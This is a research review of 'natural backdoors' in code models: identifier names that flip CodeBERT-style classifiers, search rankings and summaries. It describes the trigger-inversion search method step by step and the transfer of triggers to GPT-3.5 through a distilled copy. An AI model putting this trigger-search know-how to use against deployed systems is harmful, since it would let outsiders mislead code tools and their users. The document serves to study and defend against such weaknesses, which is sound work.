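# Causes of backdoor-like behaviour in code models: training data and training procedure

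## What backdoor-like behaviour in code models is, and what would show its cause

A code model is a neural network trained on program code to classify, search, summarise, repair or write it. Such a model can change its answer whenever a particular name, phrase or context appears in the input, as if someone had planted a backdoor, even though nobody intended this. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT to tell defective functions from sound ones. It classified one function as defective, and that function lacked validity checks on critical variables. When they renamed the variable `device_id` to `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, CodeBERT classified the function as sound, although the checks were still missing.

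A name may have this effect because the training data accidentally links certain words with certain answers. The cause may instead be the training procedure, which means everything about how engineers train a model apart from the data.

### How training works

A network computes with numbers, so software first splits the text of a program into tokens, which are whole words or fragments such as `device`, `_` and `id`. The model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, often tens of thousands, and each token has its own row of numbers. The software splits a name that is not in the vocabulary into smaller tokens from the list.

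At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number for how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones) and slightly changes the model's weights, its internal numbers, in the direction that lowers the loss. It doesn't check whether the model lowered the loss in the way the engineers intended. The optimiser is the rule that turns the loss into weight changes, and the learning rate sets their size. The training procedure includes both of these, along with the engineers' choices of batch size, number of passes through the data, objective that defines the loss, and order of the training stages.

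Most code models go through at least two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-Coder, an openly released model, was pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on a smaller dataset made for one task. CodeBERT's defect detector, for example, learned from 21,854 labelled functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and Qemu. Some models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts instead of copying reference answers. A scoring rule rewards each attempt, for example for passing a set of tests, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely.

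A trigger here means a feature of the input that shifts a model's output in the same direction across many different inputs. A code classifier picks one label from a short list, so a trigger only has to change that choice. A model that writes code or comments produces one token after another, so a trigger has to change particular words in a longer output or the quality of the whole program.

Researchers mostly measure a trigger's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs whose output changes to the target when the trigger is added. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) instead counts every triggered input that gets the target answer, including those that would have got it anyway. Suppose a detector answers "sound" for 80 of 200 functions, and for 140 once they carry the trigger. The ASR is 70% by this second definition, but the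 trigger changed only 60 answers. For code search, where the output is a ranked list, the usual measure is average normalised rank (ANR), the mean position of the altered snippet divided by the length of the list. A snippet halfway down scores 50%, and a lower score means a stronger trigger. Both measures need a baseline. If any odd name flips a third of a detector's answers, an ASR of 35% for one particular name is weak evidence that the name is special.

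### What counts as a backdoor

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor vulnerability without reference to how it got there. Write f for the model, x for an input with correct answer y, and g for the change that puts the trigger in. They ask for four properties:

- The model works normally: its average loss on ordinary inputs, E[L(f(x), y)], stays under a small threshold.
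- The trigger is exploitable: f(g(x)) comes out as some wrong answer yₜ that an attacker might want.
- One trigger serves many inputs: the same g works on most members of the class under attack. Together with the previous property, this amounts to a small E[L(f(g(x)), yₜ)] over that class.
- A human's reading does not change: a person would classify g(x) as they classify x, even if they notice the trigger.

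Nobody can compute the last property directly, so Tao and colleagues limit how far g may move the input, for instance by capping the number of pixels it changes. In a film-review classifier they tested, a g that used only the word "tomatoes" flipped the classifier's label on 90% of the test reviews.

The definition fits code fairly well, but not perfectly. Renaming identifiers consistently doesn't change what a program does, which is a firmer guarantee than any available for photographs. But people also use names to understand code. In one of Chen and colleagues' code-search cases, changing `path` to `filename` raised a snippet in the results for a query about reading from a file, and a human searcher might well have ranked it higher too. The defect detectors in their study also only loosely meet the requirement that the model work normally, since they classified just 60 to 66% of test functions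 correctly with two labels to choose from.

A planted backdoor is a trigger and response that someone deliberately put into a model. In Hussain and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, an attacker determines both the trigger and the prediction, and introduces them by altering training examples or by changing the weights or architecture directly. By that definition, CodeBERT's odd variable name is not a backdoor. Tao and colleagues' four properties cover both cases, which they distinguish by the model's history. They call backdoors in clean models "inherent". Their earlier preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), used "natural", and researchers working on code have kept that term. A natural backdoor is a trigger and response found in a model trained normally on data that nobody tampered with.

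Whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally can affect who is able to exploit it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes planted backdoors that only someone with a secret key can use, whereas anyone who finds a naturally occurring weakness can use it.

A universal adversarial perturbation is closely related to a backdoor trigger. It is a single small change, computed by optimisation against a trained model, that makes the model misclassify nearly any input. Tao and colleagues distinguish it from backdoors because, in its standard form, it changes every pixel by no more than a set amount and isn't designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from natural triggers by origin. They say that a perturbation exploits the model's sensitivity and needn't resemble anything in the data, while a natural trigger comes from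 features the model learned from the training set.

That distinction is harder to maintain than it seems. Chen and colleagues also found their triggers by optimisation, using trigger inversion, which searches for the token sequence that best pushes a model's outputs to a chosen target. The fragment `Choice` from the opening example never occurs in the defect-detection data. They answer that the search only reveals a reliance the model already had. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each trigger. If a "natural backdoor" must by definition be rooted in the data, no experiment could count against the claim that data cause natural backdoors. The definition by history avoids this problem because it leaves the cause open.

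### Is it only brittleness under a new name?

Neural networks often fail on odd inputs, which raises the question of what the word "backdoor" adds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting planted backdoors, discusses this question. Its summary uses the term "natural" trojans, with the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Its technical chapter uses "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" implies intent and no one has tampered with a model that is merely brittle.

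In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that pasting a tennis ball into a picture makes an ordinary, untampered image classifier answer "tennis ball". They also planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto cat pictures and leaving the labels correct. They argue that, without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a feature that was already there. People searching for planted triggers constantly run into this problem. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), which draws lessons from a 2023 competition, describes strings that set off the planted behaviour although the attacker never chose them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) warns that a search must leave out tokens with a strong natural tie to the target response. For image models, *EX-RAY* (2021) proposes counting a trigger as natural if the internal features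 it changes largely coincide with those that separate the two classes anyway. The user has to set the threshold for how much overlap is enough.

Chen and colleagues reply that the triggers are more specific than general fragility, because they come from correlations that the model learned from ordinary data. They also concede that a feature can be predictive for good reason. A call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, is real evidence of a memory bug. They would use the term "natural backdoor" only where the model relies on a feature "abnormally", far beyond what the rest of the code supports. They admit that this boundary is not always clear, and they give no numerical threshold for it.

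The objectors have the better case about the word "backdoor". A trigger that nobody planted is a kind of brittleness, one that can be reused and that pushes the model's errors in one direction. Such a failure is still worth explaining, whatever it is called, and the reply to the objectors includes a testable claim about its cause.

### Shortcuts

Chen and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is shortcut learning, in which a model comes to rely on a surface feature of the code instead of what the code does.

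Suppose a team trains a classifier to find functions that leak memory, using 1,000 functions, half of which leak. One hurried programmer often named temporary variables `scratch`. The name occurs in 100 of the functions, and 95 of those leak. This is a dataset bias, an association between a surface feature and a label that holds in the training set but not in the task. To classify these 100 functions properly, the model would have to follow each allocation along every path to see whether the program releases the memory. It could instead answer "leak" whenever `scratch` appears and be right 95 times out of 100. This second rule is far easier to reach through small changes to the weights, and it lowers the loss almost as much. A classifier that learned it would flag a clean function with a variable named `scratch`. If the name has this effect in most clean functions, and the classifier is otherwise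 good, the name meets the four properties.

### Three kinds of evidence

Someone who suspects that the name `scratch` is a trigger could start by counting how often it appears in leaky functions. Here, 95% of the functions containing it are leaky, against a base rate of 50%. This association shows that the model could have learned to use the name as a shortcut, but not that it did. Counts can also mislead when there are many names to check. If half of all functions are leaky, a name that occurs in just five unrelated functions has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring only in leaky ones. Among 3,200 such names, about 100 will look like perfect predictors by chance.

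Comparing models can also reveal associations, but these don't establish a cause either. Reese and colleagues looked at clean models that at least half of the competing detection teams had wrongly flagged as tampered with. In one round, on text classifiers, 36 of 252 clean models were wrongly flagged in this way, and half of the 36 were trained on the same dataset, one of 11. The 36 also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on inputs altered to mislead it. Wrong flags were therefore associated with both the training data and the training procedure. Reese and colleagues say that establishing a causal link would need further work; the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on that dataset.

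An input test changes the input to a trained model and measures how its output changes. For example, a tester could rename a variable to `scratch` in 200 clean functions, rename it to a neutral word in the same 200, and compare the outputs. This can establish that the name causes the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues ran a version in which they removed one token at a time from their triggers, and called it a "causal intervention". The description is fair, but they intervened on the input, so the result concerns only what activates the behaviour. It would be the same whether the model had learned the link from a skewed dataset or had it left over from an accident of optimisation.

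Finding out how the behaviour got into the model requires a retraining test, which changes one thing about the training data or procedure, keeps the rest fixed, and measures the behaviour again. For example, one could replace `scratch` with random names throughout the training set, retrain the model, and repeat the input test. If the false warnings go away, the association was needed for them. Only retraining tests give direct evidence about training as a cause, because only they vary the training itself.

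Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the pictures in a small image dataset, relabelled those pictures as a single class, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset, so the number of red-square pictures varied between models. For each number k, they took the models trained on k red-square pictures and averaged their responses to red-square pictures outside their own training half. They called this average g(k). The strength of the feature is g(k+1) − g(k), the difference that one more example makes. These measurements give a dose-response curve for the trigger. The trigger was planted, so the curve isn't direct evidence about natural backdoors, but the same measurement would work for `scratch`. It would take too much compute for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

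In smaller retraining tests, a single retrained model proves little, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. Even if the old trigger no longer works, the new model may have others that nobody has searched for.

### Data or procedure?

The two candidates are not always rivals. Imagine that the leak-finding team retrains under four conditions and gets these (again invented) success rates for `scratch`:

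| | 5 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 60% | 8% |
| Balanced data | 4% | 3% |

Suppose that with long training the model learns to follow the memory itself and no longer needs the name. A researcher who compares the two datasets at 5 passes will conclude that the data caused the trigger. Another who keeps the skewed data and varies the number of passes will conclude that the procedure caused it. A third who varies the passes on balanced data will find that the procedure hardly matters. All three measurements are correct, because the trigger needs both the skewed data and the short training. The 60% therefore can't be divided into a share for each.

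Something like this is plausible in real models, because the data determine which associations a model can learn and the procedure affects which of them it ends up using. Tao and colleagues, who regard the dataset as the main cause, still saw triggers weaken when they retrained an image model with smaller batches, and they suspect that batch size changes which shared features the model picks up. A finding that the procedure has little effect therefore holds only for the dataset and range of settings tested. Chen and colleagues, for example, varied seven settings, all of them in fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, data and procedure are harder to separate, because the model learns from its own attempts, so a change to the scoring rule soon changes the data as well.

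## Identifier names that act as triggers in CodeBERT and similar models

Chen and colleagues found the renamed variable that fooled CodeBERT during a much larger search for natural triggers in several code models. They then investigated whether the training data or the training settings had caused the triggers, and they blame the data. They write in their list of findings that dataset bias "can be one of the causes", but call it "the primary cause" in their conclusion. The weaker wording fits their evidence better.

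### Models, tasks and targets

They fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, separately for each of four tasks:

- In defect detection, the model labels a C or C++ function as defective or sound.
- In code search, it ranks Python functions against an English query. The training data are 251,820 functions with their comments from CodeSearchNet, a public collection.
- In code summarisation, it writes a one-sentence comment for a Python function. The training data are the same.
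- In code repair, it rewrites a faulty Java function. The training data are 46,680 examples from a collection called Bugs2Fix.

They also tested summarisation on unmodified versions of StarCoder (1 billion weights) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). They concede that the three fine-tuned models, which they used for most of the detailed analysis, are small compared with recent ones.

Someone searching for a trigger has to choose a target, which is the wrong answer the trigger should produce. Defect detection has only two labels, so Chen and colleagues tried both. For code search, they looked for names that raise a snippet's ranking whenever the query contains "file" and, separately, "data". They also tried to swap "open" with "close" and "write" with "read" in summaries, and `true` with `false` and `==` with `!=` in repairs, each in both directions. That makes 12 targets for each of the three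 fine-tuned models and 4 for each of the other two, or 44 scenarios.

### How the search finds a trigger

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. Trigger inversion holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the token sequence t that minimises

L_inv(t) = E[L(f(x ⊕ t), yₜ)]

where f is the trained model, x is an ordinary function, x ⊕ t is the same function with t inserted as an identifier, yₜ is the target and L is a loss. For a classifier, L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. If a detector gives "sound" a probability of 0.1 for some function, the loss is 2.3. A name that raises the probability to 0.6 brings the loss down to 0.5 and flips the label. In code search, L is the squared gap between 1 (a perfect match) and the model's match score for the query and the altered snippet. In summarisation and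 repair, it is low when the model gives the target word a high probability.

Tokens are discrete, so nobody can nudge `path` one per cent of the way towards `filename`. Chen and colleagues used a method called EliBadCode, which an overlapping team, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), had presented in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*. It works as follows:

1. Shrink the vocabulary by dropping every token that could not be part of a legal identifier. For CodeBERT and Java, this leaves 15,838 tokens out of 50,265.
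2. Pick a place for the trigger in each sample function. To do this, replace each identifier in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word, and choose the identifier whose replacement changes the model's loss least.
3. Start from a random sequence of tokens, insert it in all the sample functions, and compute the gradient of the loss for each slot in the sequence. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how far the loss would fall if some other token took that slot. Keep a shortlist of the most promising tokens for each slot.
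4. Build a batch of candidate triggers, each of which changes one random slot to a random token from its shortlist. Run the model on all of them and keep the one with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, and do the whole thing again for every target.

In their tests, Sun and colleagues used five-token triggers, 64 tokens per shortlist, 64 candidates per round and 30 sample functions per class.

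Step 2 searches at the identifier positions where the model is least sensitive to change. Sun and colleagues designed the method to recover planted triggers, but they knew that the search also finds other strings that flip a model's answer, and these are less likely to work at the least sensitive positions. They illustrate the difference with a CodeBERT detector in which they had planted the name `testo_init`. The planted name changed the answer at every identifier position they tried. A string they had produced by optimisation, `evalCodeoOpenraught`, did so only at certain positions, which tended to be the ones where the detector was sensitive to any change.

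This makes sense when a model contains a planted trigger. An untampered model has none, so the filter only makes disruptive strings harder to find. Chen and colleagues do not report whether their natural triggers work at every position, as `testo_init` did, although checking this would have been an easy way to tell the two apart.

A vocabulary of 15,838 tokens gives about 10²¹ possible five-token sequences, and the search picks the one that works best, so it would be surprising if it found no trigger. The important questions are how strong the triggers are and whether they are related to the training data.

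### How strong the triggers are

The averages over each task's targets were:

| Task and measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, ASR | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Summarisation, ASR | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Repair, ASR | 5.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Code search, ANR | 27.2% | 28.1% | 26.5% |

StarCoder averaged 5.4% and DeepSeek-Coder 7.1% on summarisation. Across all five models, 31 of the 32 summarisation and repair targets stayed below 15%. The exception was on CodeT5, where one trigger changed "open" to "close" in 22.4% of summaries.

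Sun and colleagues, who use the same measure for code search, say that the attacked snippets start in the middle of the list, at 50%. From there, an ANR of 27% means that a snippet moves from 50th to 27th place out of 100. Planted triggers in their experiments moved it to about 10th. On defect detection, Chen and colleagues found that planted triggers reached an ASR close to 100% in all three models.

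Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are "prevalent", which is true in the sense that their search always returned something. But Tao and colleagues define a backdoor as one that should work on most inputs of the class under attack. Of the 38 targets that Chen and colleagues measured by ASR, only three passed 50%, all in defect detection (one in CodeBERT and two in UniXcoder). Most of the rest fall between 1% and 15%. Chen and colleagues do not report how often some other odd name would have had the same effect, so an arbitrary rename might work as well as the repair triggers at 1% or 2%.

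The triggers' strengths also seem to vary considerably between runs of the search. In a later comparison in the same paper, the same method on the same kind of CodeBERT detector found only one trigger for one target label, with an ASR of 9.3%, compared with 18.1% in the main results. For the opposite label, the triggers it kept averaged 32.5%, compared with 57.2% in the main results. The method kept only triggers within 10 points of the best one, so the best in that run can't have been much above 42%. I would therefore treat all of these figures as results of a single search that may have missed stronger triggers.

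One example from Chen and colleagues shows that their changes only loosely count as harmless renames. They gave StarCoder a short Python method that sends an `item_close` command, and StarCoder's comment described a function that runs when the user clicks on the close button. When they replaced `id` with `jupyter_eid`, the comment described a function that opens the project in the editor. But `id` was a quoted key in the data that the method sends, not a variable name, so changing it alters what the program does. The original comment wasn't very accurate either, since the code contains no button.

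### Transfer between models

If models trained on the same data share a trigger, it more likely comes from the data than from an accident in one model's training. Chen and colleagues tested this for code search and summarisation. They searched for a trigger using two of the three fine-tuned models at once, then tried it on the third. For comparison, they took triggers from a model fine-tuned on Python functions and tried them on a model of the same architecture fine-tuned on Java functions.

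The triggers generally became weaker in both tests but still had some effect, and they weakened less when the models shared a dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned on the same data learn the same patterns and so develop similar weaknesses.

This is some evidence that the weakness comes from the training data, but the comparison is uneven. A string that has to work on two models at once is more likely to work on a third, whatever causes the weakness, whereas the comparison triggers only had to work on one. Python and Java programmers also use the same English words in names, so a trigger that transfers from one language to the other could work because of the architecture or because of a pattern present in both datasets.

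In at least one case, a trigger found on the other two models worked better on CodeBERT than the one found on CodeBERT itself. The task was to turn "close" into "open" in CodeBERT's summaries, and CodeBERT's own trigger had a success rate of only 1.25%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the search overfits its triggers to the small sample of functions it uses.

They also tried GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI. The search needs gradients, which OpenAI does not provide, so they made a copy by distillation, training a small model to imitate the larger one's answers. They had GPT-3.5 write summaries of Java methods drawn from a set of about 170,000, and fine-tuned a 350-million-weight model on the results. The copy was fairly close to GPT-3.5 by automatic measures, scoring 32.2 against 33.6 on METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference summary. They then searched the copy for triggers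 and tried these on GPT-3.5.

One of the four triggers, which turns "open" into "close", transferred to GPT-3.5 with an ASR of 12%. Two others worked on the copy but not on GPT-3.5, and the last failed even on the copy. The 12% rate shows that an outsider can sometimes find a usable string without seeing the weights, but it is little evidence about causes. The two models may share learned links between certain names and certain verbs because the copy was trained on GPT-3.5's summaries, but any two models that use the English words in identifiers would share some of those links anyway.

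### Triggers that the search misses

EliBadCode keeps improving one sequence, so the triggers it returns tend to be variations of each other. Chen and colleagues wrote a modified search, ScanNBT. After ten updates in a row without improvement, it stores the best trigger, bans that trigger's tokens and restarts from a random sequence. For one of the two defect-detection targets in CodeBERT, ScanNBT raised the share of distinct tokens among the triggers from 21% to 93%, while their average strength stayed about the same. The triggers whose causes Chen and colleagues examined came from the older search, so they are probably a narrow sample.

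The same limit applies to unlearning, which repairs a model by fine-tuning it a little further on correctly labelled functions that contain the trigger. Unlearning reduced the average ASR from 37.7% to 1.9% in CodeBERT's defect detector and from 68.1% to 1.2% in UniXcoder's. As Chen and colleagues point out, it can only remove known triggers. Its success is also weak evidence about where a trigger came from, because a few hundred counterexamples can overwrite the model's response to a trigger whether the model learned it from skewed data or acquired it some other way.

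### Scoring tokens for dataset bias

To test the data hypothesis, Chen and colleagues looked for tokens that occur unusually often together with the target in the fine-tuning data. For each code token t they compute x_t, the share of its occurrences that fall under the target. With "file" as the target, this would be the share of functions containing `filename` whose comment contains "file". They then compare that share with those of all other tokens:

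z = (x_t − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the shares over the whole vocabulary and σ is their standard deviation. They call a token biased if its z-score is above 3.

Chen and colleagues describe this threshold as a confidence level of about 99.73%, which is easy to misread. In a normal distribution, 99.73% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so 0.135% lie above the upper limit. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with normally distributed scores, about 67 tokens will exceed 3 by chance (50,000 × 0.00135). Real shares are unlikely to be normally distributed, since they can't fall below zero and most tokens have little to do with files. The number of tokens above the threshold could therefore be much larger than 67, but they do not report it.

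Rare tokens cause a different problem, because the z-score formula does not account for how often a token occurs. With an invented mean share of 2% and standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a token that occurs in 10,000 functions, 3,500 of which mention files, has a share of 35% and a z-score of 6.6. A token that occurs in only one function, which happens to mention a file, has a share of 100% and a z-score of 19.6. A single coincidence therefore scores far higher than a well-supported association. Enough such coincidences would also inflate σ and push real associations below the threshold.

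The usual remedy is to compare each token with chance instead of with other tokens. *CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a dataset of commonsense statements, does this to check whether single words give away the labels. The standard statistic for such a test is

z = (x_t − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the overall share of examples with that label and n is the number of times the token occurs. With p₀ at 2%, the common token now scores about 236 and the rare one 7, which is the right order. A score of 7 for one occurrence is still absurd, because the formula assumes a reasonable number of occurrences, and *CKBP v2* accordingly ignores words with fewer than 20. It also makes the threshold stricter to allow for testing 3,852 words at once. It ended up with 83 suspicious words.

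Chen and colleagues took their threshold from *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which searches code datasets for watermarks, patterns that an owner plants to prove later that somebody trained on the data. *DeCoMa* applies the threshold with two safeguards that Chen and colleagues do not describe for their own scores. First, it drops any pair of patterns that occurs in fewer than 0.04% of examples (fewer than about 100 functions in a dataset the size of CodeSearchNet's Python part), because rare pairs distort the mean. Second, it discards pairs that also stand out in ordinary code from elsewhere, such as `numpy` with `np`, or `os` with `path`, since programmers often write these together. The second safeguard would probably treat `filename` and "file" as an ordinary pair rather than an anomaly.

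### What the scores show

These are the CodeBERT triggers that Chen and colleagues scored. Where a token passed the threshold, its z-score follows in brackets.

| Target | Tokens in the trigger |
|---|---|
| "file" in the query | align, FN, loads, sam, filename (6.50) |
| "data" in the query | process, Correct, Data, data (17.77), csv |
| "open" becomes "close" | company, sell, close (3.42), Compare, Close (6.42) |
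| "close" becomes "open" | oho, tight, opened, Online, Open (3.89) |
| "write" becomes "read" | portion, Answer, Read (10.51), Read (10.51), READ |
| "read" becomes "write" | rite, Length, Write (10.32), Write (10.32), Write (10.32) |

Every trigger contains at least one biased token, which is unlikely to be chance, even given the doubts about the threshold. If as many as 10% of all tokens passed the threshold, a random sequence of five tokens would contain a biased one 41% of the time, and six random sequences would all contain one about 0.5% of the time. This suggests that the search favours tokens associated with the target in the data.

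Chen and colleagues then tested whether a strong association in the data is enough to make tokens an effective trigger. They used the five tokens with the highest z-scores as a trigger in code search. These did only slightly better than five random tokens, and much worse than the triggers that the search had found. Chen and colleagues infer that biased tokens must be combined with particular other tokens to take effect.

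That could be right. Given how the score treats rare tokens, it is also possible that some of the top five occur too seldom for CodeBERT to have learned anything from them. Either way, a high score evidently isn't enough to make a strong trigger, which counts against a simple version of the data hypothesis. For the target "file", `filename` is either one of the top five or less biased than all of them.

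Their best evidence comes from the experiment in which they removed one token at a time from each trigger. Removing an unbiased token usually changed little, and removing the biased one changed much more. When they took `filename` out of the "file" trigger, the ANR went from 30.99% to 40.86%, so the snippets fell back about ten places in a list of 100. (Their main results give 23.59% for the same model and target, and they do not explain the difference.)

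From a starting point of 50%, the full trigger added 19 points and the version without `filename` added 9. About half of the effect therefore came from `align`, `FN`, `loads` and `sam`, none of which had been identified using the score. Some of these may be weaker cues of the same kind, as `loads` is for a function that reads files. Others may affect the model for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

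### Shortcut or fair cue?

All the biased tokens in the table either are the target word or contain it, which the z-scores don't show. The search inserted `Read` twice and `READ` once to make CodeBERT output "read", and it inserted `filename` to rank a snippet higher for queries about files.

Code with a variable called `filename` usually handles a file, and the function's comment will probably include the word "file". A code-search model should learn this association, which is the same kind of evidence as the call to `strcpy` that Chen and colleagues accept as legitimate. The z-score can't distinguish such a cue from a backdoor in their sense, because it measures how unusual an association is in the data, not how heavily a model relies on it.

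Researchers who study language datasets have disagreed about when to call a correlation like this spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues (2021) assume that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label, which makes every correlation between a single feature and the label spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even when changing the word would not change the correct label, and that the correlation can be absent even when changing the word would change the correct label. He argues that almost every word correlates with something, so deciding which correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the subject.

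Eisenstein's view fits code search more clearly than summarisation. A search engine has to respond to single words to be useful, and a snippet about filenames is a better candidate for a query about files. But a function that closes a connection still closes it when one of its variables is called `oho_tight_opened_Online_Open`, so a summary that says "open" is wrong. A human reader in a hurry might make the same mistake, though, because the name is misleading.

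CodeBERT's internal representations loosely fit this milder reading. In defect detection, Chen and colleagues compared how far planted and natural triggers move the model's representation of a function at each layer. A planted trigger moved it by 1.1 units in layer 7 and 6.7 in layer 8, after which the altered functions formed their own cluster. A natural trigger moved it gradually, reaching 2.8 in the last layer, and the altered functions stayed mixed in with the others. This is roughly what one would expect if natural triggers work through the same features the model uses for every name, though a generally unstable model might look similar.

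The removal experiment changes only the input, so it shows that CodeBERT responds to `filename` but not whether it learned to do so during fine-tuning. CodeBERT was pretrained on a large amount of code and comments, and could have learned to associate `filename` with "file" then.

Nobody has run the retraining test for these triggers. It would involve breaking the link between `filename` and "file" in the fine-tuning data, retraining the model, and measuring both the strength of the old trigger and the quality of the search results. If the trigger became weaker and the results stayed as good as before, the token was a shortcut learned from the fine-tuning data. If the results also became worse, the model had been using a legitimate cue. If neither changed, the link came from somewhere else, most likely pre-training.

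### The defect detectors

All of this concerns code search and summarisation. Chen and colleagues computed no z-scores for defect detection, where the triggers are strongest, but they do give counts for the tokens in `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`. In the defect-detection data, `TYPE` occurs in 2,867 functions and `word` in 312, but `Operation` occurs in 7, `Token` in 2 and `Choice` in none. Fine-tuning can hardly have taught CodeBERT much about the last three. An association between `TYPE` and sound functions might explain part of the effect, but Chen and colleagues report neither the association nor the effect of removing `TYPE`.

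These triggers may work only because the detectors are weak. Their accuracy of 60 to 66% is not far above guessing, and a classifier that has learned so little may put many functions close to the boundary between its two labels, where almost any change could flip the label. Ruling this out would require knowing how often random names of the same length flip the label. Chen and colleagues make that comparison for code search, but not for these detectors.

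Low accuracy alone can't explain why the triggers work, though. CodeT5 has the lowest accuracy of the three models, at 60.4%, but its triggers are by far the weakest, flipping only 6.4% of labels. UniXcoder has the highest accuracy, at 65.6%, and its triggers flip 68.1%. The dataset alone can't explain the results either, because all three models learned from the same 21,854 functions and their ASRs still differ by a factor of ten. The data may well explain why the same one of the two labels was the easier target in all three. The difference in ASR must come from the models, from how their makers trained them, or from the search having worked better on some architectures than on others.

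## Does the training procedure matter? Retraining with other settings

The three defect detectors differ so much despite learning from the same functions that the training procedure is an obvious possible cause. Tao and colleagues retrained an image model under different settings, and Chen and colleagues later did the same with CodeBERT. Both teams concluded that the data matter more, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion, that triggers often survive ordinary changes of settings.

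### Natural backdoors in image and text models

Tao and colleagues downloaded 54 ordinary models, 40 for images and 14 for text, and found 315 natural backdoors in them, with at least one in each model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* gives the same total for 56 models, two of which analyse compiled programs. The team started from 20 published ways of planting backdoors and searched the untampered models for the same kinds of trigger. For images, they accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted one.

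Some of these forms allow large changes to the picture. One replaces half of it with half of a picture from another class, and had an average ASR of 99.95% in 20 small image classifiers. Many people would hesitate over such a picture too, so this form hardly meets the team's condition that a human's reading should not change. A form that slightly warps the picture reached only 31.5%. Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that such warping does not happen in the real world, which would fit the idea that triggers come from the data. But a form that adds a faint, noise-like pattern reached 95.5%, and ordinary photographs don't contain that pattern either.

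The experiments on causes used models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and two kinds of trigger. A patch trigger overwrites a limited number of pixels, while a style trigger changes features such as colour and texture across the whole picture. For each kind, the researchers looked for one trigger that makes a model classify pictures of any class as class 3, and another that only has to make it classify pictures of class 5 as class 3. In the dataset's standard numbering, class 3 is cats and class 5 is dogs.

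### Do triggers carry over between models?

To test whether the dataset was a cause, the researchers searched for triggers that worked on three models with different architectures (network layouts), then tried them on five more models trained on the same pictures. Most triggers had an attack success rate above 70%, although the any-class style trigger succeeded only about half the time on three of the five models. Guessing among the ten classes would succeed 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that all the models learned the same misleading features from the shared data.

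But all eight models learned from the same pictures, so this experiment did not vary the dataset. It included no model trained on different pictures of the same ten classes. If the dataset is the cause, the triggers should be weaker on such a model. The 10% baseline is also too easy to beat, because it does not measure how often an arbitrary patch of the same size would make a model output "cat".

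In another experiment, Tao and colleagues changed the data by training three models on different random selections of 80% of the pictures. The patches they found for all three models were mostly blue. These patches had ASRs of 92 to 95% on the models they came from and 81 to 96% on the other two. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that models trained on similar data inherit similar weaknesses. That may be right, since a random selection preserves any bias that runs through the whole dataset. But the change was mild, because any two of the selections shared 80% of their pictures on average. Both teams also take a trigger's survival in their procedure experiments to show that whatever had changed was unimportant. By the same reasoning, this result would count against the data as a cause.

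The results across architectures were more mixed. The team built triggers on two models from one family of common image networks (ResNet, VGG or DenseNet) and tested them inside and outside that family. The VGG triggers had high ASRs on all the VGG models and much lower ones elsewhere, except for the dog-to-cat patch, which worked across architectures. The team believes this patch's effect comes from the dataset. But dogs and cats also look alike, which may make many classifiers easy to push from one label to the other.

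They also compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which has a very different design. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, although both models had been trained on CIFAR-10. A dog-to-cat trigger found on the transformer had an ASR of 80.4% there and 72.4% on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, while those from ResNet-50 looked like random pixels. These may be two different kinds of weakness. A cat-like trigger should carry over because any good model has to learn what cats look like, but a pattern that fails on another network trained on the same pictures probably depends on the particular network.

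### Retraining an image model

For the training procedure, Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 from scratch, changing one of six settings at a time and trying two alternatives for each. The settings were batch size, number of passes, learning rate, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), optimiser and schedule (the plan by which the learning rate changes during training). Every retrained model stayed within two percentage points of the original's accuracy. They then tried the four triggers from the dataset experiment on each one:

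- Reducing the batch size from 256 to 128 or 64 lowered the ASR of all four triggers by around 20 points, which left it at roughly 50% or more.
- Switching the optimiser to Adam had a noticeable effect on the any-class patch.
- Both alternative schedules affected the any-class style trigger.
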